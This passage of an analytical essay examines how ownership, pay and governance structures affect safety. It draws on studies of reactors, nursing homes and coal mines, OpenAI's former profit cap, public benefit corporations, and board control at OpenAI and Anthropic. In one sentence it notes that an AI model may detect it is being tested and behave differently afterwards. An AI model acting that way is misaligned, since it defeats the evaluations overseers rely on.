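Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, since a company that hides its faults will have fewer recalls. Boards may also grant more options when a company is launching many new products, and those launches could lead to more recalls regardless of how the leader is paid. The study is suggestive evidence that options make products less safe, but it is weaker than the evidence that options make share prices more volatile.

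Pressure to meet profit forecasts may also affect safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their article republished by Metroforensics (2017) describes a sample of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly workplace records. After controlling for other factors, they found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or narrowly beat its forecast. Without those controls, according to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 at the others.

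Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. A rush of orders could explain part of this, because it might raise profits and tire workers. But if managers do cut corners to reach a target, these companies would look safer in a study of financial risk, because they delivered the profits investors expected.

In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. These companies also invested more in safety, and their managers were more likely to discuss it on calls with investors. Harm to workers seems to come from pressure to meet a numerical target that leaves out safety, rather than from analysts' attention itself.

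### Nuclear reactors and nursing homes

Changes of owner have affected safety very differently across industries. Around 2000, US utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for electricity. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to make more money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The new owners also generated more electricity.

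The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the research on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales did not make reactors more dangerous by these measures.

Hausman suggests that the new owners took care because shutdowns were expensive. Once built, a reactor produces electricity cheaply, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. The utilities had less reason to worry about shutdowns, because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. This explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman also warns that the data cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that limited liability leaves owners with too little incentive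 to prevent one.

Results were much worse in nursing homes. Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,674 US nursing homes that such funds bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. The data cover 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people.

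The nursing homes took in healthier patients after private equity funds bought them, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance between patients and nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the closest one belongs to a fund is partly a matter of luck. They estimated that going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by about two percentage points, a relative increase of 11%. That implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

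Without the distance method, the increase was only 0.3 percentage points, so the larger figure depends heavily on whether distance affects patients only through their choice of home. Gupta and colleagues found almost no relation between distance and how ill patients were, which supports the method. They also found that nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after the purchases, which is a plausible cause of the increase. The homes did add registered nurses for the sickest patients, and the harm was greatest among patients who were less ill.

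The funds had strong reasons to raise profits quickly. Their managers typically keep 20% of the gains, which works much like an option, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled after the purchases. The homes also lost little money by giving bad care, because the government paid them a fixed amount per day regardless of quality, and earlier research had found that patients hardly responded to published ratings.

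A reactor's owner, by contrast, loses money as soon as a fault shuts the plant, and inspectors look for faults before an accident happens. So whether the desire for profit protects people or endangers them can depend on the industry.

### Evidence from coal mines

Reactors and nursing homes differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Coal mines allow a closer comparison because researchers can follow the same mine as its owner or inspectors change.

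Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, used records from 4,257 US mines to study what happened when a publicly traded company bought a mine or a mine's owner went public. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. Violations of the most dangerous kind did not increase. Output per hour worked rose by 13%.

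These managers seem to have accepted small chances of disaster in return for more coal. All of the effect came in years when the coal price was falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that managers feel great pressure to improve results in those years because shareholders, unlike a private owner who runs the mine, cannot easily tell whether low profits are due to bad luck or bad management.

When the federal mine safety agency closed or moved local offices, some mines ended up farther from their inspectors. Violations then rose at those with listed owners but not at privately owned ones. The effect of listing appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters. One explanation is that private owners take more care when they live among the miners.

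This is better evidence than a comparison of industries because owners did not choose where the inspectors moved. However, owners decided when to sell a mine or list the company, so mines that changed hands might have become more dangerous anyway, although Gilje and Wittry found no sign of a trend beforehand.

Accidents elsewhere also affected how carefully companies ran their mines. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examined mines in states where another mine had had a disaster. In the second year afterwards, their accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and their productivity was 11% lower. A nearby disaster makes any further accident more expensive for a mine's owner, so the result suggests that mines could have been safer all along if their owners had accepted lower productivity.

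Private equity had a better record with workers than with patients. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell after funds bought listed companies. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at between 11% and 15%. In an earlier draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such fall at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement to less pressure for short-term results. Taken with the coal evidence, this suggests that pressure from the stock market can be worse for safety than a determined private owner, at least where injuries are recorded.

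These studies mostly cover harm to workers or customers, who can at least try to find another employer or supplier. A company that hurts too many of them might struggle to replace them. People who are neither have no such influence, so companies may take even less care to protect them.

### Why a limit on taking profits can protect quality

Nonprofits are common in fields such as child care and hospitals, where a provider can cut quality after the customer has paid. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains why even a selfish founder might choose this form. A nonprofit's founder can take profits only as perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, which are worth less than cash. Cutting quality is therefore less tempting, and customers who understand this will pay more.

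In their model, the founder sells a product and only then decides on its quality, q, which no court can verify. Quality costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. The founder also suffers a personal cost of b for each unit by which quality falls short of the ideal, perhaps from a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. A for-profit founder raises quality until

c′(q) = b

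where c′(q) is the cost of a little more quality. A nonprofit's founder values each dollar of profit at only d, which is less than one, and raises quality until

d × c′(q) = b.

If c(q) = q²/2 and b = 1, the for-profit founder chooses a quality of 1. If perks are also worth half as much as cash (d = 0.5), the nonprofit founder chooses a quality of 2.

The result depends on the founder having some reason other than money to care about quality. If b is zero, both founders choose the lowest quality available. The effect on external harm likewise depends on the leader caring about the people harmed. In the version of the developer example where the fast plan adds $5bn to the company's average value, a leader who received 1% of that would gain $50m. If harm to outsiders troubled the leader as much as losing $30m, the leader would still choose the fast plan. If a legal restriction made each dollar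 of gain worth only 50 cents to the leader, the $50m would be worth $25m, and the leader would choose the careful plan. A leader who did not care about outsiders would choose the fast plan with or without the restriction.

External harm also weakens the founder's reason to accept the restriction. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, customers pay the founder higher prices because they benefit from better quality. Strangers who might suffer from an AI accident pay the developer nothing. A selfish founder would therefore need some other reward, such as donations or employees who prefer to work for a careful company. Glaeser and Shleifer consider the need for donations probably the most important reason to choose nonprofit status.

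In the model, the nonprofit form also becomes less attractive as profits grow, because the founder gives up more. The promise is worth little if the founder can collect the customers' money and then convert to a for-profit company. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law made such promises fairly credible, because it restricts what happens to a nonprofit's wealth when it converts.

Warren's *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* reviews research that broadly supports the theory. Nonprofit hospitals tie less of their chief executives' pay to performance than for-profit hospitals do, and nonprofit credit unions charge lower penalty fees than banks. But nonprofits behave more like for-profit companies when money is short, presumably because the first dollars of profit keep them open. A nonprofit that constantly needs money may therefore be less restrained than its legal form suggests.

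Direct evidence on hidden quality is harder to find. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research showing that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit ones did. They also point out that researchers have trouble measuring quality that a court cannot verify, so studies may find no difference even where one exists.

### Which of these industries AI most resembles

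AI can cause several kinds of harm, and they resemble different industries.

| Kind of failure | Cost to the developer | Who can see it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults in a product on sale | Lost customers almost at once | Customers and rivals | Reactors |
| Bad advice that users can't recognise as bad | Little, if users stay | Few people | Nursing homes |
| Slow harm spread across many people | Little for years | Researchers, eventually | DuPont |
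| A rare but severe accident | Possibly the whole company | Nobody for certain beforehand | Listed coal mines |

Commercial pressure should work best against obvious faults. A trained model, like a finished reactor, has already cost its owner a lot of money, and the owner loses income whenever it is out of use. If a regulator could reliably find dangerous models and order them withdrawn, developers would have a strong financial reason to keep their models safe.

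The comparison with reactors works less well for the decision to release a model. Hausman studied plants that were already running, where taking care helped avoid lost sales. Before a release, more testing delays sales, so the same desire for income pushes the developer to hurry. The developer is then closer to a mine manager who can raise output by accepting a small chance of disaster.

AI models are also harder to inspect than mines. An inspector can look at a mine's roof supports, but a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently after the test. Most of developers' risk management is still voluntary. Developers have had embarrassing public incidents, which may encourage caution much as a disaster at a neighbouring mine does, but these incidents provide little information about the chance of something far worse.

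For the most serious risks, AI development therefore looks more like coal mining under listed owners than nuclear power. One important difference is that the miners who died worked for the company, while a severe AI accident could harm almost anyone.

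## What a cap on profits does to incentives

A profit cap is a compromise between a nonprofit, which can offer investors nothing, and an ordinary company, which doesn't limit their gains. OpenAI had a cap from 2019 to 2025, and no other large developer is known to have tried one.

### OpenAI's cap from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Three years later it had raised only $137m (Griffin, 2025, *Who should control AI?*), and it expected to need billions for computing power and staff. In *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (STVP, 2024), a talk at Stanford, an OpenAI speaker recalled that it was much harder to persuade people to give money to a nonprofit.

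In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit's control and capped the returns of investors and employees (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, the excess would be far larger than the capped payments. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10m investment would have to return $1bn before the cap took effect, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up much like any other AI startup.

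OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor, so the multiple of 100 never applied to everyone. It expected later caps to be lower because later investors would be taking less risk. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1bn in July 2019, was not part of the first round. By 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collected the little that outsiders knew. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that the size of the cap was still not transparent.

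Some of the terms became public in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 gave the company's target return as $92bn, about seven times its investments, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) put at about $13bn. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported that the $92bn would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year until Microsoft had received it all.

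David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have to pay out $275bn to satisfy everyone with a capped claim. The nonprofit held one of these claims, capped at $6.08bn, which was 100 times the value the parties had put on the intellectual property it contributed. It would therefore get about 2% of the first $275bn and all of any payout beyond that.

These figures should be read with some caution. The $92bn comes from Microsoft's own document, but the $275bn comes from a witness for Musk. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer's testimony, according to Local News Matters.

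The October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% and Microsoft 27%.

### How a capped claim responds to risk

Let V be the value of the whole company, D its debts and K the most that its investors may receive between them. The investors get

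min(max(V − D, 0), K).

The part inside the outer brackets is the ordinary shareholders' payoff, which starts to rise once the company is worth more than its debts. With a cap, it stops rising when the company is worth D + K.

Investors' incentive to take risks depends on where the company's value stands relative to its debt and the cap. Suppose the company owes $60bn, the cap is $100bn, and the company is worth only $65bn, which leaves its investors $5bn. A gamble with an even chance of leaving it worth $90bn or $30bn would lower its average value to $60bn but raise the investors' average to $15bn. They would want to take the gamble, and the cap wouldn't deter them because even the good result is below it.

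Now suppose the company is worth $160bn, which is just enough for its investors to reach their $100bn cap. A project with an even chance of leaving the company worth $220bn or $140bn would raise its average value by $20bn. But the investors would get either $100bn or $80bn, so their average payout would fall by $10bn and they would oppose the project. If the company were worth $400bn, they would be indifferent to a gamble of that size, because they would get $100bn either way.

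The OpenAI speaker at Stanford compared capped equity to a bond, because the company owes its investors a finite amount. The comparison fits a company near or above its cap, whose investors, like lenders, have little to gain from further success. When a company is far below its cap, its investors have the same incentives as ordinary shareholders.

The party entitled to the excess receives

max(V − D − K, 0).

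The claim on the excess is also a call option, with a set price of D + K. While the company is worth less than that, the option's holder loses nothing if the company's value falls further. So a cap moves some of the incentive to take risks from the investors to whoever gets the excess.

### A cap in the $60bn example

Without a cap, shareholders in the original example prefer the fast plan, by $65bn to $60bn. The table shows the effect of a $100bn cap.

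| $bn | Careful plan | Fast plan, success | Fast plan, accident | Fast plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Investors, capped at 100 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Party entitled to the excess | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Whole company | 120 | 190 | 20 | 105 |

With the cap, the investors get $60bn from the careful plan and an average of $50bn from the fast one, so they now prefer the careful plan. A cap of $400bn would not change their choice, because they would get only $130bn even if the fast plan succeeded.

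In this example, any cap below $120bn makes the investors careful. In the version where a rival wins customers during the testing, the investors would get only $40bn from the careful plan, so a $100bn cap would no longer be low enough to make them careful, and the cap would have to be below $80bn. Whoever sets a cap must do so years before anyone knows these numbers.

If profit above the cap goes to a nonprofit, as at OpenAI, the nonprofit gets nothing from the careful plan and $15bn on average from the fast one. If the nonprofit also controls the company, the party choosing between the plans is the only one to which the cap has given a new financial reason to gamble.

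The nonprofit's purpose may restrain it. The fast plan costs outsiders $100bn on average, so the board would still choose the careful plan if it gave outsiders' losses more than 15% of the weight it gave the nonprofit's income. But the directors might sincerely believe that the nonprofit could do more good with $30bn than the delay would.

OpenAI's restructuring changed the incentives of both the nonprofit and the other shareholders. A nonprofit with 26% of the developer's ordinary shares would get $15.6bn from the careful plan and $16.9bn on average from the fast one. It would therefore gain only $1.3bn from choosing the fast plan, instead of $15bn. The other shareholders, however, would again prefer the fast plan.

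### When OpenAI's cap would have begun to bind

On Schizer's figures, the nonprofit would have received money as residual owner only after OpenAI had paid out $275bn. Some investors might have reached their individual caps much sooner. Someone who invested when the company was worth $1bn, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, would have reached the cap when the company was worth about $100bn, if no later investors had diluted the stake.

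OpenAI was worth less than the $275bn threshold for most of the time the cap was in place. Investors valued it at $157bn in October 2024, so its value could still have risen by three-quarters before reaching the threshold. They valued it at $300bn in March 2025 and $852bn by the time of the trial. The threshold was also rising. A 20% increase would have taken it to about $330bn, and new investors' claims would have raised it further. If OpenAI had kept the cap, it would therefore have begun to bind in 2025 or soon after.

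This is a rough estimate, because a valuation reflects what investors expect, while the cap limited what they were paid. Because investors look ahead, a cap can also affect incentives before payouts reach it. Suppose a research project has a 1% chance of adding $10tn to the company's value. It is worth $100bn on average to ordinary shareholders, but at most $2.75bn to investors who can receive no more than $275bn. Anyone who invested in OpenAI mainly for the small chance of an enormous success had given up most of the potential gain.

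A cap on profits barely changes investors' incentives in most decisions about releasing a model. A launch that doubled OpenAI's value in 2022 or 2023 would have left its investors as a group far below their limit, so they had almost the same reason to want it as investors in any other startup. Griffin reports that after ChatGPT launched in 2022, the nonprofit worried that the structure would still reward risky, profit-driven releases until the cap took effect.

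The investors had no vote on releases either. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A cap could have influenced this board only by reducing the pressure from investors and employees for quick profits. The cap seems unlikely to have made OpenAI noticeably more careful before 2025, and it was gone before the end of that year.

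### The case for caps

One of OpenAI's two reasons for its cap was to share the proceeds of a very large success, and the cap was well suited to this even if it never affected a decision. On the 2023 terms, and ignoring later investors, the nonprofit would have been due more than $400bn of an $852bn company, even after two annual increases of 20% in the cap. The nonprofit's shares were worth about $200bn at the time of the trial. This comparison overstates the cap's advantage, because later investors would have had claims too and might not have invested on those terms. The shares also pay the nonprofit more than the cap would if the company does badly and its equity is worth less than about $360bn, using the original $275bn threshold.

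The cap was also meant to make investors and employees balance commercial success against safety. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a legal analysis of OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures, Weiss (2026) explains that most people will give up some money to protect others, but only up to a point, so fewer will choose the money if the possible profit is smaller. Weiss accepts that a cap low enough to matter brings the interests of shareholders and society somewhat closer together where they conflict.

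The argument for a profit cap resembles Glaeser and Shleifer's case for nonprofits. However, the nonprofit form makes every dollar of profit worth less to the founder, while a capped investor values each dollar in full up to the cap and not at all beyond it. A cap therefore does nothing to discourage the ordinary corner-cutting of a company that is still trying to become profitable.

A company that caps profits can still raise far more money than a pure nonprofit. Microsoft invested about $13bn in OpenAI under such a cap, almost a hundred times what OpenAI had raised in donations by 2018.

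### The objections

Some investors care more about strategic benefits than about the profits a cap limits. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. Microsoft's 2023 agreement gave it exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's work, and the cap did not limit what Microsoft could earn by selling products built on it. An investor in that position, or one that sells the company chips or electricity, may want faster releases however low its cap is.

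Weiss also argues that a cap can turn investors against safety. He imagines a startup worth $100m with two equal owners, Romeo and Juliette, where only Romeo's payout is capped. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120m, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90m because of its cost. Juliette gains $2.5m on average, so she supports it. If Romeo's cap is $50m, he gets either $50m or $45m, so he loses $2.5m on average and opposes it. If his cap is $5m, the feature doesn't affect his payout, so he is indifferent. If it is $500m, he agrees with Juliette.

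Weiss's arithmetic is right, but he treats safety as the gamble. In the release decision, testing is the safer choice, and a cap makes investors favour it. Even his safety feature would make the company's value steadier if the $100m were an average of good years and ruinous lawsuits, because the feature would prevent the lawsuits. His objection is stronger for long-term safety research, which has a certain cost and may produce nothing. Investors close to their cap have little reason to pay for that research.

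Caps can also make it harder to raise money. Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few huge successes. Suppose a fund puts $10m into each of 100 startups, and 99 fail while one returns 200 times the investment, turning the fund's $1bn into $2bn. If returns were capped at 100 times the investment, the fund would only get its money back. If they were capped at seven times, Microsoft's multiple, it would be left with $70m. Such a fund could accept a low cap only from a company that was already likely to succeed.

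Employees face a similar choice, since startups often pay lower salaries and make up for it with shares. Weiss expects a company with a cap to lose some recruits to rivals without one, or to pay higher salaries and have less to spend on research. His argument is theoretical, and OpenAI's growth doesn't suggest a severe handicap. It had about 100 employees in 2019, and more than 700 signed a letter to its board in late 2023. Weiss thinks OpenAI's famous founders and scarce talent allowed it to attract investors on unusual terms that an ordinary startup could not get.

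Judging by OpenAI's record, the most damaging objection to a cap is that the parties can renegotiate it. A cap costs investors little while the company is small, so they have most reason to fight it when it is about to bind. By then the company may badly need their money, especially if its rivals have no cap. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed. The 20% annual increases were already a large concession, since they would have raised the $275bn threshold to about $1.7tn over ten years if OpenAI had paid nothing out. Then, in late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6bn from investors on the reported condition that it remove the cap within two years.

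The nonprofit stood to lose most from the change, and it was hard to say what it should get in return. Its claim on profits above the cap would pay out only if OpenAI made that much, which might never happen, so the claim's value depended on how large those profits might be. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* discusses early reports that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit a stake worth around $37.5bn.

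Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still removed the cap, and neither attorney general objected to the final terms. In a summary of his argument for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss suggests that structures like these may be better at advertising a commitment to safety than at enforcing it. That seems about right for the cap, which would have been harder to remove if the nonprofit had not also been responsible for a company that needed more money from its investors.

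## Public-benefit and conventional companies: duties and control

When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic already had, it gave up its cap on investor returns and took on a rule about what its directors must consider. Such a rule makes a company more careful only if its directors want to be careful or someone else can force them to be.

### What Delaware law permits and compels

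OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) explains that the law doesn't put any of these first, and that Delaware's courts have not yet defined a proper balance.

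Courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors of a conventional company made honestly and on good information, so its board could delay a model on the grounds that an accident might ruin the company. The board's legal position would be weaker if it admitted to giving up shareholders' money to benefit others. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, a classified advertising website, whose founders said they were protecting its service to the community. The judge held that whatever a for-profit company does for other people must eventually benefit its shareholders.

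The difference matters most when caution costs the company money. In the version of the $60bn example where a rival wins customers during testing, the careful plan leaves the company worth $5bn less on average but spares outsiders an average loss of $100bn. The board of a public benefit corporation could say openly that it was testing to protect outsiders, while an ordinary board that wanted to test would have to argue that the fast plan was worse for the company than it looked.

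Delaware also protects these directors from lawsuits. A director who makes an informed decision, with no personal conflict of interest, meets the duty to balance interests unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Almost any release date for an AI model would pass that test. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the public has an interest in the company's purpose. Someone injured by an AI model may have a claim against the company, but can't sue its directors for balancing interests badly.

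Shareholders can sue over the balance if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2m of its shares, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for Anthropic's shares on November 20. At that price, $2m would buy about 22,500 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case. Most would have little reason to demand more caution if speed made their shares more valuable, but a fund with a stake in nearly every listed company might worry about a severe accident's effect on its other holdings.

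Latsonas adds that Delaware's attorney general could sue in principle. Attorneys general have had real influence over OpenAI, but mainly because they supervise charities and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, is controlled by a charity.

The law also gives outsiders little help in judging how well a company pursues its public benefit. Delaware requires a report to stockholders on that benefit only every two years, and the company need not publish it or have anyone check it. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the public-benefit form gives managers a lot of leeway in how they report on themselves. He also worried that a board with several competing aims can cite whichever one suits its decision.

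A company can also drop public-benefit status fairly easily. Since 2020, this has required only an ordinary majority of the votes, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Delaware previously required two-thirds.

Public-benefit status permits a board to sacrifice profit for safety, but requires it to do little more than consider safety. The status is useful to directors who already want to be careful but fear a lawsuit from investors, and it constrains other directors very little.

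### How xAI dropped its public-benefit status

A company can give up public-benefit status with little consequence, as Elon Musk's xAI did. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI began as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023 and a month later became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public-benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended its charter again to end the status and did not announce the change.

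In November 2024 xAI sued OpenAI, in litigation over whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. It repeated the claim in May 2025. The claim was false, which became public that August after a legal advocacy group looked into xAI's filings.

For 15 months, customers, regulators and the court did not know that xAI had dropped the duty. If the duty had visibly restrained xAI, somebody would probably have noticed the change sooner. Nevada requires benefit corporations to report annually on their public benefit, and a missing report was about the only outward sign. This is a single case, and it doesn't show whether the directors made different decisions in private before May 2024. But it suggests that a duty is a weak safeguard when the people who owe it can remove it and nobody outside the company can object.

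### OpenAI: a nonprofit with the votes

A company's charter can also give control to people with little or no claim on its profits. This could change decisions more than a duty to balance interests would, because someone who gains little or nothing from a fast release might be able to stop it.

The OpenAI Foundation owns only about 26% of the company, and Latsonas puts the holdings of staff, former staff and investors other than Microsoft at 47%. The Foundation controls the company through separate stock, called Class N, which lets it appoint and remove directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. They present this as a danger to investors, and both belong to a coalition that has criticised the restructuring.

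The Foundation would keep its votes if it sold its shares, which could be an advantage for outsiders. In the original $60bn example, the shares give it a small average gain from the fast plan, so its interests currently lean slightly towards that plan. If it sold the shares and invested the money elsewhere, it would gain nothing from the fast plan. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Foundation will receive additional ownership if the company reaches a valuation milestone, and this reward works much like an option.

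On safety and security matters, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests, according to Fried and Reiter in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. This is far stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule. A committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, traces the committee's power to an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025.

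No other large developer is known to have given a body outside its management such an explicit power to stop a release. There are three reasons to doubt how much use it will be:

- OpenAI's charter does not define "safety and security decisions", as Bracy and Aguilar complain. Management could argue that bringing a launch forward by a month to match a rival is a commercial decision.
- The committee has to step in for anything to change. In the normal course of events an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough.
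- Mostly the same people sit on both boards. Fried and Reiter found that the Foundation had put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI has taken some steps to limit the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board as a nonvoting observer.

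### Anthropic: founders, a trust and the staff

Anthropic divides control among more people. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven founders jointly hold a single share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Ordinary investors split the remaining 49.9%, no matter how many shares they own in total, so they can't outvote the founders when the founders agree.

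The Class F share has no claim on profits, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their other shares and keep this control. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the vote, it splits in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly.

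Existing trustees choose new ones, and each serves a renewable one-year term. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the design was a gamble on the trustees' character, and noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees.

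The trust's majority of four seats on the seven-member board is not fully secure. For one of the four, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), describes this procedure, based on an account in TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, sits on the nominating committee.

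The trust can therefore count on filling only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. An empty seat could also weaken the trust. In October 2026 one of its four seats was vacant, leaving it with three of the six sitting directors. The charter then in force normally let the chief executive break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

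Before Anthropic's listing, stockholders had another way to overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. As loops found, the charter contained no such clause, so the power had to come from the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still criticized the undisclosed terms days before the company filed for its share sale.

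The new voting shares make it much less likely that investors alone could end the trust. If ending it takes a supermajority of the general vote, public shareholders can't reach that threshold without the founders. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now needs substantial agreement from several parties, and employees have their own class of shares for votes on certain protections.

None of this settles who can stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule that sends such a release to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills.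 But if management and the board both wanted to release a model, the trust would have to replace directors before the launch. The new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, and the whole process might take longer than testing the model would have.

Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the listing but have no vote on general matters. They and other suppliers can still influence the company through contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautions that holding these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

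### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Conventional companies can separate votes from profits too. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet in the same way, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. The practice is spreading. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

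Founders with this much power don't have to fear a takeover or a shareholder revolt. The managers of mutual thrifts had similar security, but they earned a fixed salary, while a founder also has a large stake in the company's gains. Founder control lets a founder be patient but doesn't require it. Shareholders couldn't remove Zuckerberg for holding back a model for a year, or stop him from releasing one early.

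| Developer | Who elects the board | Who inside can stop a release | Who gains from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The chief executive, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Microsoft, staff, other investors and the Foundation |
| Anthropic | The trust (four seats, one with a check) and the founders (three) | Management or the board | Founders, staff, Amazon, Google and public shareholders, but not the trustees |
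| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk, or a board he elects | Musk and other shareholders |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Management, or a board the two founders elect | The founders and other shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, or a board he elects | Zuckerberg and other shareholders |

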